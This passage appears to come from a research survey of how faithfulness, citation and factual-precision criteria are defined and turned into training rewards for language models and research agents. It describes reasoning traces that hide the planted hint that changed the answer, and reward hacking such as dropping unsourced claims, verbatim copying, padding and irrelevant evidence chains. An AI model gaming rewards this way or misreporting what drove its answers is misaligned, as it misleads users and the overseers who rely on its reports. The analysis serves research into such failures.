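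Later users have not always kept all three parts of *FaithEval*. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that relates the benchmark to legal work, lists only the 2,400 unanswerable and 1,500 inconsistent items. A score from that selection measures whether a model detects missing or conflicting evidence, but not whether it follows a false source.

The support rule also treats a model that always declines to answer as faithful, because it makes no unsupported claims. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by testing each question with two contexts, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model must answer with the first and abstain with the second. A correct answer with the second context counts against the model, because it may have come from memory.

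Instructions about defects can also affect how a model handles sound sources. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to prompts with normal contexts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. A reward for reporting conflicts therefore needs examples without conflicts, to penalise false reports.

### Faithfulness to the reasoning behind an answer

Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how well the written reasoning matches the process that produced the answer, with or without a source document. Pham and colleagues distinguish this "process faithfulness" from "context faithfulness", which is whether the source supports each step. A model that misreads a document and reasons openly from the misreading is faithful to its process but not to the document. The reverse happens when a model guesses the right answer and then writes a justification that the document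 supports.

A correct final answer is weak evidence of either kind of faithfulness. In Pham and colleagues' human-labeled test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one step that the source didn't support still reached the right answer. The figure may not hold for ordinary traces, because the test set contains cases on which model judges disagreed.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses "faithfulness" differently again, to mean that the final answer agrees with the written reasoning. Human annotators agreed strongly on this, and a judge can check it by reading. But a made-up justification passes easily if it ends in the answer given.

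*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) divides process faithfulness into three properties. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer.

- The chain is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known, so that $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
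- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

The properties are logically independent. A reasoning chain may logically lead to the answer even though the model ignores it, and a model may depend on a chain that omits part of the prompt that influenced the answer. Necessity can't be judged from a transcript alone, because testing it requires changing the chain and observing the effect.

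Most experiments use a narrower test, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model acknowledges it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) calls this a "specific form of faithfulness", chosen because a model's internal reasoning is hard to determine. In Jia and colleagues' terms, an unacknowledged hint that changes the answer is a failure of completeness.

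Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. They tested three small models and found that when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the chain of thought had affected those answers even though it omitted the hint. The same chain of thought can therefore fail a completeness test and pass a necessity test.

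They also sampled repeatedly to see whether a model would ever mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence that hints were omitted only for brevity. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give about the same result, and most individual traces would still omit it.

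### Three classifiers on the same traces

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the result of a hint experiment depends on the classifier used to analyze the reasoning traces. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

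There were five types of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study, gives their wording. A sycophancy hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, and a consistency hint attributes it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A metadata hint puts the answer in tags labeled as an answer key. A grader hint presents it as the answer an automated grading system expects, and an "unethical" hint presents it as obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key.

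Three classifiers then decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

- The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counted as an acknowledgment.
- The second, called the pipeline, accepted every pattern match and sent the remaining traces to three language models, which decided by majority vote.
- The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. A passing mention was not enough.

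The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the patterns alone, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet. The pattern-only figure is doubtful because Young's separate rates for the five hint types imply about 82%. The comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet is consistent throughout.

| Hint type | Traces | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet (%) | Gap (points) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | +43.4 | 0.06 |
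| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | +33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | +9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | +2.9 | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6 | 69.7 | +12.9 | 0.28 |

Model rankings also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only twelve models.

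Young illustrates the disagreement with a trace in which the model reports the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry and concludes, "I also arrive at B." The trace passes the pattern check because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because it presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason for the answer. Young calls the first standard "mention" and the second "dependence", and concludes that they are different constructs with the same label.

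### Different constructs or worse classifiers?

One possible objection is that all three classifiers are meant to measure the same thing and some do it badly. A list of patterns can't distinguish an admission from a passing reference, and Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right.

The companion study gives this reply some support. The pipeline's three models and Sonnet received the same prompt, which asked whether the hint was "load-bearing". Sonnet passed 722 traces that the pipeline failed, about a quarter of all 2,768 disagreements. In each of these, the patterns found nothing and the three models voted no, so judges with the same instructions reached different verdicts. Young shortened the traces to 4,000 characters for the three models, which may explain some of the differences. Others may be errors. In one metadata example, Sonnet accepted the phrase "expected format"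 as an implicit reference to the answer key, which seems generous.

Young's explanation fits the sycophancy hints much better. For these hints, the pipeline passed 883 traces that Sonnet failed, and failed only two that Sonnet passed. In Young's figures for this hint type, the patterns alone reached 96.8%, so the three models added almost nothing, and nearly all the disputes were between a text match and a judgment of dependence. A more capable judge would not resolve these disputes, because they are about the rule.

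Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for outside influence can follow up any mention of the professor. For someone who wants to know why the model chose B, a trace in which the model claims to have reached B independently is misleading and should fail, as it does under the stricter rule.

None of the classifiers could establish what caused the answer. The evidence for that came from comparing the hinted run with the unhinted one. Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

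### One question under each definition

Suppose a system retrieves an ibuprofen leaflet that sets a limit of 1,200 mg in 24 hours. The user asks how many 400 mg tablets an adult may take in a day, and the prompt contains a planted hint that a professor believes the answer is three. In repeated runs without the hint, the model answered "two", so the hint changes its answer. The table shows grades for three possible traces, plus a fourth in which the professor's answer is four.

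| Reasoning and answer | Leaflet supports the answer | Leaflet supports every step | Mentions the hint | Admits relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The limit is 1,200 mg, and 1,200 ÷ 400 = 3." Three. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B: "The professor suggests three. The limit is 1,200 mg, and 1,200 ÷ 400 = 3, so I agree." Three. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C: "I am relying on the professor's answer." Three. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
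| D: "I am relying on the professor's answer." Four. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four answers agree with the reasoning before them, so a consistency criterion can't distinguish between them. A reward for source-supported steps favours A, while a reward for admitting the hint's influence favours C and D, even though following D would put the patient over the limit.

B fails the second test only because the leaflet doesn't mention the professor. Under a literal reading of Pham and colleagues' definition, a step that mentions the hint introduces a claim the source doesn't support. A reward based on that reading would teach the model to leave the hint out. Counting the whole prompt as a reference would avoid this.

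A judge who sees only the transcript cannot detect the omission in A, because a model that ignored the professor and did the sum could have written the same text. The runs without the hint are needed to show that the reasoning leaves out what decided the answer.

### Specifying "the response is faithful"

A designer who wants source faithfulness could replace the phrase with a criterion such as this:

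> Every factual claim in the final answer follows from the leaflet. The answer may combine statements from the leaflet and use general knowledge to interpret its terms, but may not add other facts. If the leaflet lacks the needed information or contradicts itself, the answer points this out. A warning that the leaflet appears to be wrong is exempt.

Other tasks need different rules, such as allowing sensible cautions that don't strictly follow from the source. The prompts also have to include both questions the source answers and questions it doesn't, with a separate criterion for answering when the information is there. Otherwise a model can earn full marks by always declining to answer.

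For chain-of-thought faithfulness, the designer needs a way to establish what influenced the answer, such as paired runs with and without a hint. The criterion can then read:

> The hint changed the model's answer, and the reasoning states that the hint was a reason for the answer. Mentioning the hint while presenting the answer as independently derived does not count.

The designer must also decide which text the judge reads. In the companion study, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in about 28.6% of the final answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and zero, so a judge would pass most of that model's responses if it read the trace and none if it read only the answer.

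## Attribution: which claims need a citation and what counts as support

Attribution means linking a claim to a source that supports it, whereas source faithfulness requires only that a supplied text support the response. Attribution matters most for research agents, models that search the web, choose their own sources and write long reports. A criterion such as "claims are properly cited" leaves the judge to decide which claims need a citation, how much of a claim the source must support, and which text to check. Developers of research agents have settled these points differently.

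### Two definitions behind current rewards

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a guideline called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence $s$ is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a typical listener would agree that "According to $P$, $s$". In one example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album was released" is attributable to the passage because it follows from the two dates.

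Annotators apply the guideline in two stages. They first read the output without the source and decide whether its meaning is clear, using any earlier conversation to resolve pronouns such as "he". They then see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the output. Hiding the source at first keeps them from using it to interpret an ambiguous sentence.

In the second stage, an output fails if any part of it is unsupported, including through misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail. Background knowledge causes difficulty here too, for example when a sentence gives the total length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy but the passage lists only the running times of the three films. Partly because of such cases, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output.

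Like source faithfulness, AIS does not depend on whether a claim is true, and the guideline leaves source quality to other measures. The three citation rewards described below have no term for source quality either, so a claim from a poor website can earn as much reward as one from a medical journal.

Gao and colleagues split attribution into two scores for their ALCE benchmark, which they introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. A ten-sentence response with one good citation and nine uncited sentences has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) notes that recall is similar to AutoAIS, an automatic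 version of the AIS test. Later work such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ALCE counts every sentence towards recall, so an uncited opening remark lowers the score as much as an uncited statistic. Its automatic checker is an entailment model, which cannot detect partial support. When Gao and colleagues compared the checker with human annotators, it was right 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were useful in the annotators' judgment.

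### Supporting sources and sources the model used

Researchers distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports a claim, from contributive attribution, which identifies a source that influenced what the model wrote. Similarly, citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim, while citation faithfulness means that the model relied on that source.

If a model recalls a dose of ibuprofen from its training data and then cites a page that happens to give the same dose, the citation is correct but not faithful. A patient can still use the page to verify the dose, but the citation would mislead a developer who wants to know why the model gave that dose, because changing the page would not change the answer.

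AIS and ALCE test only whether the source supports the claim. To test whether the model relied on the source, researchers need an experiment like those with planted hints. They would remove or alter the source, run the model again and see whether the claim changes. The rewards below accept only citations to material the agent retrieved. This rules out invented references, but an agent can retrieve a page and still write from memory.

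*AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful attribution" in another sense. Choi and colleagues removed a citation from a passage in a published paper and trained a model to find the paper the author had cited. The reward was 1 for that paper and 0 for any other. Accuracy on 299 test passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. This reward gives no credit for a different paper that supports the claim equally well, and it doesn't check whether the cited paper supports the claim. Choi and colleagues leave both matters to a later stage and use the author's citation as a proxy for the intended source. The score therefore measures agreement with a human author, not what influenced the model.

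### DR Tulu: a grade for each claim

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an open research agent with eight billion parameters. The main reward came from rubrics written for each prompt, which another model updated during training. A separate citation reward worked as follows:

1. A program extracts the claims in the report, together with the identifiers of the snippets cited for each claim. A snippet is a piece of text that a search or browsing tool returned.
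2. For a cited claim, a judge reads all its snippets together and grades their support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). This grade is the claim's recall, $r$.
3. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
4. For a cited claim, the judge also decides whether the snippets are relevant. Precision, $p$, is 1 if they are and 0 if not. An uncited claim automatically gets a precision of 1.
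5. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of $r$ and $p$, and $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims.
6. The format term, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent retrieved. It is 0 if the report has no citations.

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

The relevance check adds very little. If the snippets give no support, $r$ is 0 and the claim scores 0, however relevant they are. If they give full or partial support, a consistent judge will also find them relevant, so $p$ is 1. In practice a cited claim scores 1, 0.67 or 0, and the precision term mainly raises the credit for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

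Precision also means something different in DR Tulu than in ALCE, which checks every citation. DR Tulu's judge reads all the snippets cited for a claim as one text, so three useless citations next to a good one don't necessarily lower the precision score.

The agent's instructions require it to support "every non-trivial claim", but the judge decides which uncited claims lose credit. If the judge's standard differs from the one in the instructions, training moves the agent towards the judge's standard.

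The same paper uses a looser rule in one of its evaluations, a set of questions about genetic diseases. When only a source's title is available, the judge is to count the claim as supported if the title suggests that the source is relevant. The training reward gives no credit for relevance alone.

### DeepRubric: "most information" is enough

*DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted this reward for another eight-billion-parameter agent and published the judge's instructions. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward, and the rubric reward 50%.

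The instructions define full support as the snippet supporting "most information" in the statement. Partial support means the snippet supports more than half of the content, while a small portion is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. A claim with two of its three details in the snippet fits both definitions, so a judge could give it 1 or 0.5. A claim that the source partly contradicts can still earn partial credit. Both claims would fail under AIS.

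A sentence needs a citation if it introduces a concrete factual claim, a number, a comparison or an attribution. Transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of cited claims are exempt. The exemptions don't include common knowledge, so a judge applying the rule literally would penalise an uncited sentence stating that ibuprofen is a painkiller.

The format term is also more elaborate than DR Tulu's:

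$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n)$$

Here $v$ is the share of identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, and $m$ is the share of cited passages that aren't trivially short. The value of $d$ rises as citations spread more evenly through the report, and $n$ rises with the number of different valid citations, reaching its maximum of 1 at six citations. A short report that needs only two sources therefore cannot earn full marks.

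### CaRR: evidence that leads to the answer

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) for questions whose short answers take several steps to find. Before training, a model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown people, places or things.

Suppose the question is which university awarded a doctorate to the chemist who led the discovery of the drug first sold in Britain as Brufen. The statements would be:

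- Britain's first brand of [drug] was Brufen.
- [Chemist] led the discovery of [drug].
- [University] awarded [chemist] a doctorate.

A judge first checks whether the agent's final response names something for each blank. It then checks whether the cited pages fully support each completed statement. Finally, a program keeps only the statements that connect to the answer through other supported statements. The reward is the number of statements kept divided by the total number of statements.

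If the agent answers "Leeds" and its pages support the first two statements but not the third, the agent scores 0 out of 3. Only the third statement mentions the university, so without it the other two have no connection to the answer. Without the connection rule, the agent would score 2 out of 3.

The judge pools the retrieved text from all the cited pages, so a citation does not have to be beside the claim it supports. The evidence reward also does not cover anything in the response outside the prepared statements, including false and uncited claims. A correct final answer receives 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how the agent's evidence compares with the best in its group. A wrong answer receives 0, regardless of its evidence.

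Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on ten responses. It was right on 95.1% of 164 decisions about support, though ten responses are too few to show much about its accuracy in unusual cases.

### Differences between the definitions

| | ALCE | DR Tulu | DeepRubric | CaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims need a citation? | Every sentence | Those the judge selects | Concrete factual claims, as identified by the judge | Statements prepared from the question |
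| Credit for partial support | None | 0.5 (0.67 after averaging with precision) | The same, but "most information" counts as full support | None |
| Is relevance enough for precision? | No, the citation must help support the sentence | Yes | Yes | No precision score |
| Text checked | Cited passages | Retrieved snippets cited for the claim | Retrieved snippets cited for the claim | All text retrieved from up to 20 cited pages |

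None of the three training rewards is guaranteed to check a whole page. CaRR comes closest, but its browsing tool returns only the first 10,000 characters of a page, plus the text around any keyword the agent searches for. The judge may therefore miss a qualification that appears further down the page.

### Scoring one report

The table shows how a report of five claims about ibuprofen would score, assuming that DR Tulu's judge exempts common knowledge and DeepRubric's judge follows the published wording literally.

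| Claim | Cited source | ALCE recall | DR Tulu | DeepRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. | Supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Taking it with food prevents this bleeding. | Discusses ibuprofen and food, but not bleeding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Adults can buy 200 mg tablets without a prescription and take up to 1,200 mg a day, for at most ten days. | Supports all but the ten days | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
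| 4. Ibuprofen is a painkiller. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Ibuprofen works better than paracetamol for back pain. | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The report as a whole fails under AIS. ALCE's checker accepts one of the three citations, so precision is 0.33 and $F_1$ is 0.25. DR Tulu's format term is 1 because all three citations match retrieved snippets, and its citation reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 = 0.72. DeepRubric's format term is at most 0.9 because the report has only three citations. Its citation reward is at most 0.60. CaRR gives no score without a question and its prepared statements.

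The two training rewards can also rank reports in opposite orders. DR Tulu's reward is 0.90 for a report that contains only claims 1 and 3, and 1.00 for one that contains only claims 1 and 4. DeepRubric's reward is above 0.90 for the first report and below 0.64 for the second. Training on these two reports would teach one agent to state common knowledge without a citation, and the other to add a detailed claim that its source only partly supports.

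### Ways to raise the score

The next table shows how changes to the five-claim report affect DR Tulu's citation reward.

| Change | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Delete claim 5 | 0.80 |
| Find full support for claim 5 | 0.84 |
| Add five cited sentences copied from snippets | 0.86 |
| Delete claims 2 and 5 | 0.93 |
| Find full support for claims 2 and 5 | 0.96 |

Deleting the two unsupported claims earns nearly as much as finding evidence for them, and it takes no searching. An agent trained on this reward alone should therefore learn to drop claims that are hard to source. DR Tulu showed no general loss of content during training. The model's coverage of the points in one benchmark's rubrics rose from 81.4% to 92.4%, probably because the main reward scores coverage. An agent could still drop hard-to-source claims that aren't in any rubric.

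Copying is a more immediate concern, because a copied sentence is almost certain to have full support. Shao and colleagues say their updated rubrics can identify and penalise reward hacking such as verbatim copying to maximise citation precision, but they don't give a rate for it. DeepRubric's judge may encourage copying further, because its description of full support includes statement and snippet being "almost identical", though this is only a prediction.

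DeepRubric's formula also gives models an incentive to pad their reports. The program treats text outside citation tags as uncited claims, and a transition that needs no citation scores 1. Five such transitions would raise the example report's average from 0.40 to 0.70 without adding any information.

Over-citation has also been mostly predicted rather than observed. DR Tulu and DeepRubric judge the snippets for each claim together, so extra citations are unlikely to lower the reward, and DeepRubric adds a bonus for up to six different ones. Zhang and colleagues expected the problem and limited CaRR to 20 cited pages, but their agent cited only 4.3 pages per response on average after reinforcement learning, up from 3.8 before. DR Tulu's reports average about 36 citations on a benchmark of scientific questions, but without a count from before training, we can't tell whether the reward increased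 that number.

The evidence is stronger for the problem that CaRR's connection rule addresses. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rule, their smaller agent's accuracy fell on all four search benchmarks, for example from 17.5% to 15.1% on BrowseComp and from 50.2% to 44.0% on GAIA. They report that the agent learned to find things that satisfied isolated statements but had no connection to its answer. The lower accuracy fits this explanation, though it doesn't show how often the agent did this.

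### Citation quality after training

CaRR improved the evidence behind answers as well as their accuracy. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the agents could finish, each with about ten prepared statements, the larger agent began with 4.5 supported and connected statements per question. Training with a reward only for correct answers reduced this to 4.0, while adding CaRR raised it to 5.2. These counts use the same definition as the reward, so they show that the agent learned what the reward measured, but not that its citations would meet another definition.

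Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on AstaBench-ScholarQA-CS2, an outside benchmark for writing reports on scientific literature. The benchmark uses a different judge model from the one used in training, so the improvement does not come only from fitting the training judge.

It is less clear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues trained the model for another 650 steps from step 650, once with the citation reward and once without. The two versions scored 86.4 and 86.7 on the benchmark, where citation precision and recall make up half the score. But both had already trained with the reward, so the experiment shows only that its benefit did not fade quickly.

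In the main run, the team switched off the citation reward at step 650 because it was slow to compute and no longer seemed to help. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. Zhu and colleagues report that while the reward was off, DR Tulu's precision fell from 90.6% at step 1,000 to 88.6% at step 1,900, and its recall fell from 76.1% to 73.7%. The final model's precision recovered to 90.5%, but its recall was lower still, at 71.6%. These are small changes in a single run, but they suggest that citation quality can decline when the model isn't rewarded for it.

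DeepRubric's agent finished with almost the same scores on this benchmark, 91.5% for precision and 72.2% for recall, up from 83.9% and 61.4% before reinforcement learning. The differences between the two rewards may therefore matter little on questions like these, or their effects may have been hidden by differences in training data, judges and length of training. Distinguishing between these explanations would take two runs that differ only in the definition of support or in the rule for uncited claims.

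## Factual precision: which claims are counted and how silence is scored

Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that a reference supports. Like the citation rewards, it requires splitting a long answer into claims and averaging the verdicts, but it covers every extracted claim, cited or not. The score depends on which statements count as claims, whether it also rewards giving more information, and how it treats a model declining to answer.

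### From sentences to claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split model-written biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They did this because a sentence is often only partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

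$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } \mathcal{C} \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. The knowledge source is Wikipedia, so this is a form of the support rule. The method assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Weighting all facts equally suits biographies better than medicine, where a wrong dose would lower the score no more than a wrong launch date.

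Human annotators could also label a fact as irrelevant to the prompt. The published figures show that irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as unsupported ones. Prompts that a model declines to answer don't count toward the score. The last two columns of the table show approximately how changing either rule would affect the scores (in percent).

| Model | Prompts declined | FActScore | Irrelevant facts left out | Declined prompts scored as zero |
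|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 14.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 64.9 |

The ranking stays the same, but ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls from 15.8 points to 7.7 when declined prompts count as zero.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other topics with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims against Google Search results. SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "he", and then checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify.

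In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that both methods extract statements that nobody could verify, such as "I am 1000% better", and often extract the same information several times. From one text about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Such repetition changes the score. If a true sentence yields four claims and a false sentence yields one, precision is 0.8, but it would be 0.5 if each yielded one claim.

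VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips opinions, fiction and advice. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. However, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked.

Skipping advice could be dangerous in a medical reward. An extractor that follows the rule literally would count "The maximum dose is 1,200 mg a day" as a verifiable claim but skip "take two tablets every hour" as advice, so the dangerous instruction would not lower the response's score.

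VeriScore also labels a claim "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or leave it open. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 2.8% contradicted. Some researchers, including Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, nevertheless call the whole unsupported share a "hallucination rate".

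### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims extracted from a response and $S$ the number that the reference supports. Precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

A model can raise its precision by writing less, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning for all three models, so stopping early would have improved the score.

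A recall term counters this by rewarding the amount of correct information. True recall would need a list of everything a good answer should contain, which rarely exists for open questions. SAFE and VeriScore instead set a fixed budget of $K$ supported claims for full marks:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If a response has no supported claims, $F_1@K$ is 0. Recall here measures only how many claims are supported. It doesn't test whether they are the claims needed to answer the question, so it differs from coverage of a rubric's points.

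The choice of $K$ strongly affects the results. In SAFE's results, as reported by Bang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K = 64$ but 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an $F_1@64$ of only 73.5 because it gave fewer facts. These values of $K$ come from the lengths that people preferred. *FactAlign* (2024) uses $K = 100$ and, following SAFE, adds to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. Without such a request, a large $K$ penalises a short answer to a simple question.

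For VeriScore, Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all models' responses in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also reports VeriScore, but sets $K$ to the median number of *supported* claims. Suppose the median response has 27 claims, of which 12 are supported. That response scores 0.44 under the first rule and 0.62 under the second. A median also depends on which models are compared, so adding one model can change the scores of all the others.

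Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider $K$ too arbitrary and report precision and the number of supported claims separately. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but Song and colleagues' formula caps it at 1.

### From evaluation to reward

Researchers designed all three metrics to evaluate finished models, but by 2026 versions of all three were used in training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how five methods use or replace them. FLAME ranks pairs of responses by factual precision and trains the model towards the better one. FactAlign labels a response as desirable if its SAFE $F_1@100$ exceeds the model's own average. KnowRL uses FActScore to give partial credit for the facts in a model's reasoning when its final answer is wrong.

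VeriScore is now the most prominent of the three in this line of work, both for evaluation and for training. The original version takes about two minutes to check a response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster version for evaluation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, reduced the time to under five seconds, and used this reward:

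$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu B$$

Here $B$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response over a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and general quality count. The team added these terms because training for precision tends to shorten answers, and because a long list of correct facts may not answer the question.

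The main model was trained with $\lambda = 0$, which removes the explicit bonus for detail. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also acts as a small bonus for detail. With perfect precision, the first term is 0.50 for one claim, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. The incentive to add claims therefore weakens as answers get longer.

### Two answers under five rules

Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen. Answer A makes two claims, and the reference supports both. Answer B makes ten claims, of which the reference supports eight. The other two are true, but the reference doesn't mention them. Five plausible definitions of factual quality give these rewards:

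| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsupported claim | 1 | 0 | A |
| Precision, $S/T$ | 2/2 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 | A |
| Supported claims over total plus one, $S/(T+1)$ | 2/3 = 0.67 | 8/11 = 0.73 | B |
| $F_1@8$ | 0.40 | 0.89 | B |
| No contradicted or false claim | 1 | 1 | Tie |

For $F_1@8$, answer A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/8, which gives 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Answer B has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 8/8, which gives 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89.

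If these two answers form a group in GRPO, the first two rules reinforce A and the next two reinforce B. The last rule has no effect on the update because both answers receive the same reward. A rubric could describe any of the five rules as "the response is factually accurate".

The $F_1@K$ ranking also depends on the budget $K$. With $K = 2$, answer A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.89. With $K = 3$, A's score falls to 0.80, so B ranks higher. Whoever sets $K$ is therefore deciding how many facts a patient's question calls for, even if they take the number from a median over unrelated responses.

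With two answers, standard GRPO ignores the size of the gap between their rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then about ±0.03 under $S/(T+1)$ and ±0.24 under $F_1@8$. Both rules push the policy towards B, but $F_1@8$ pushes about eight times as hard.

### When the model declines to answer

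Suppose the policy also produces answer C, which consists only of "I don't know". It passes both all-or-nothing rules because it makes no claims, so it ties with A under "no unsupported claim". It scores 0 under $S/(T+1)$ and $F_1@8$. Its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. FActScore leaves such responses out of the average, whereas Amatya and colleagues give responses without claims a precision of zero. A benchmark can easily leave a response out, but GRPO needs a reward for every response in the group, so a developer who turns FActScore into a reward has to decide what score to give these responses.

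The options show more clearly on short factual questions with known answers, such as those in SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA results for two models. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The table shows how these two models, and one that always declines, score under four methods.

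| Treatment of abstention | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an error | Correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Neutral | Percentage correct − percentage wrong | −4 | −51 | 0 |
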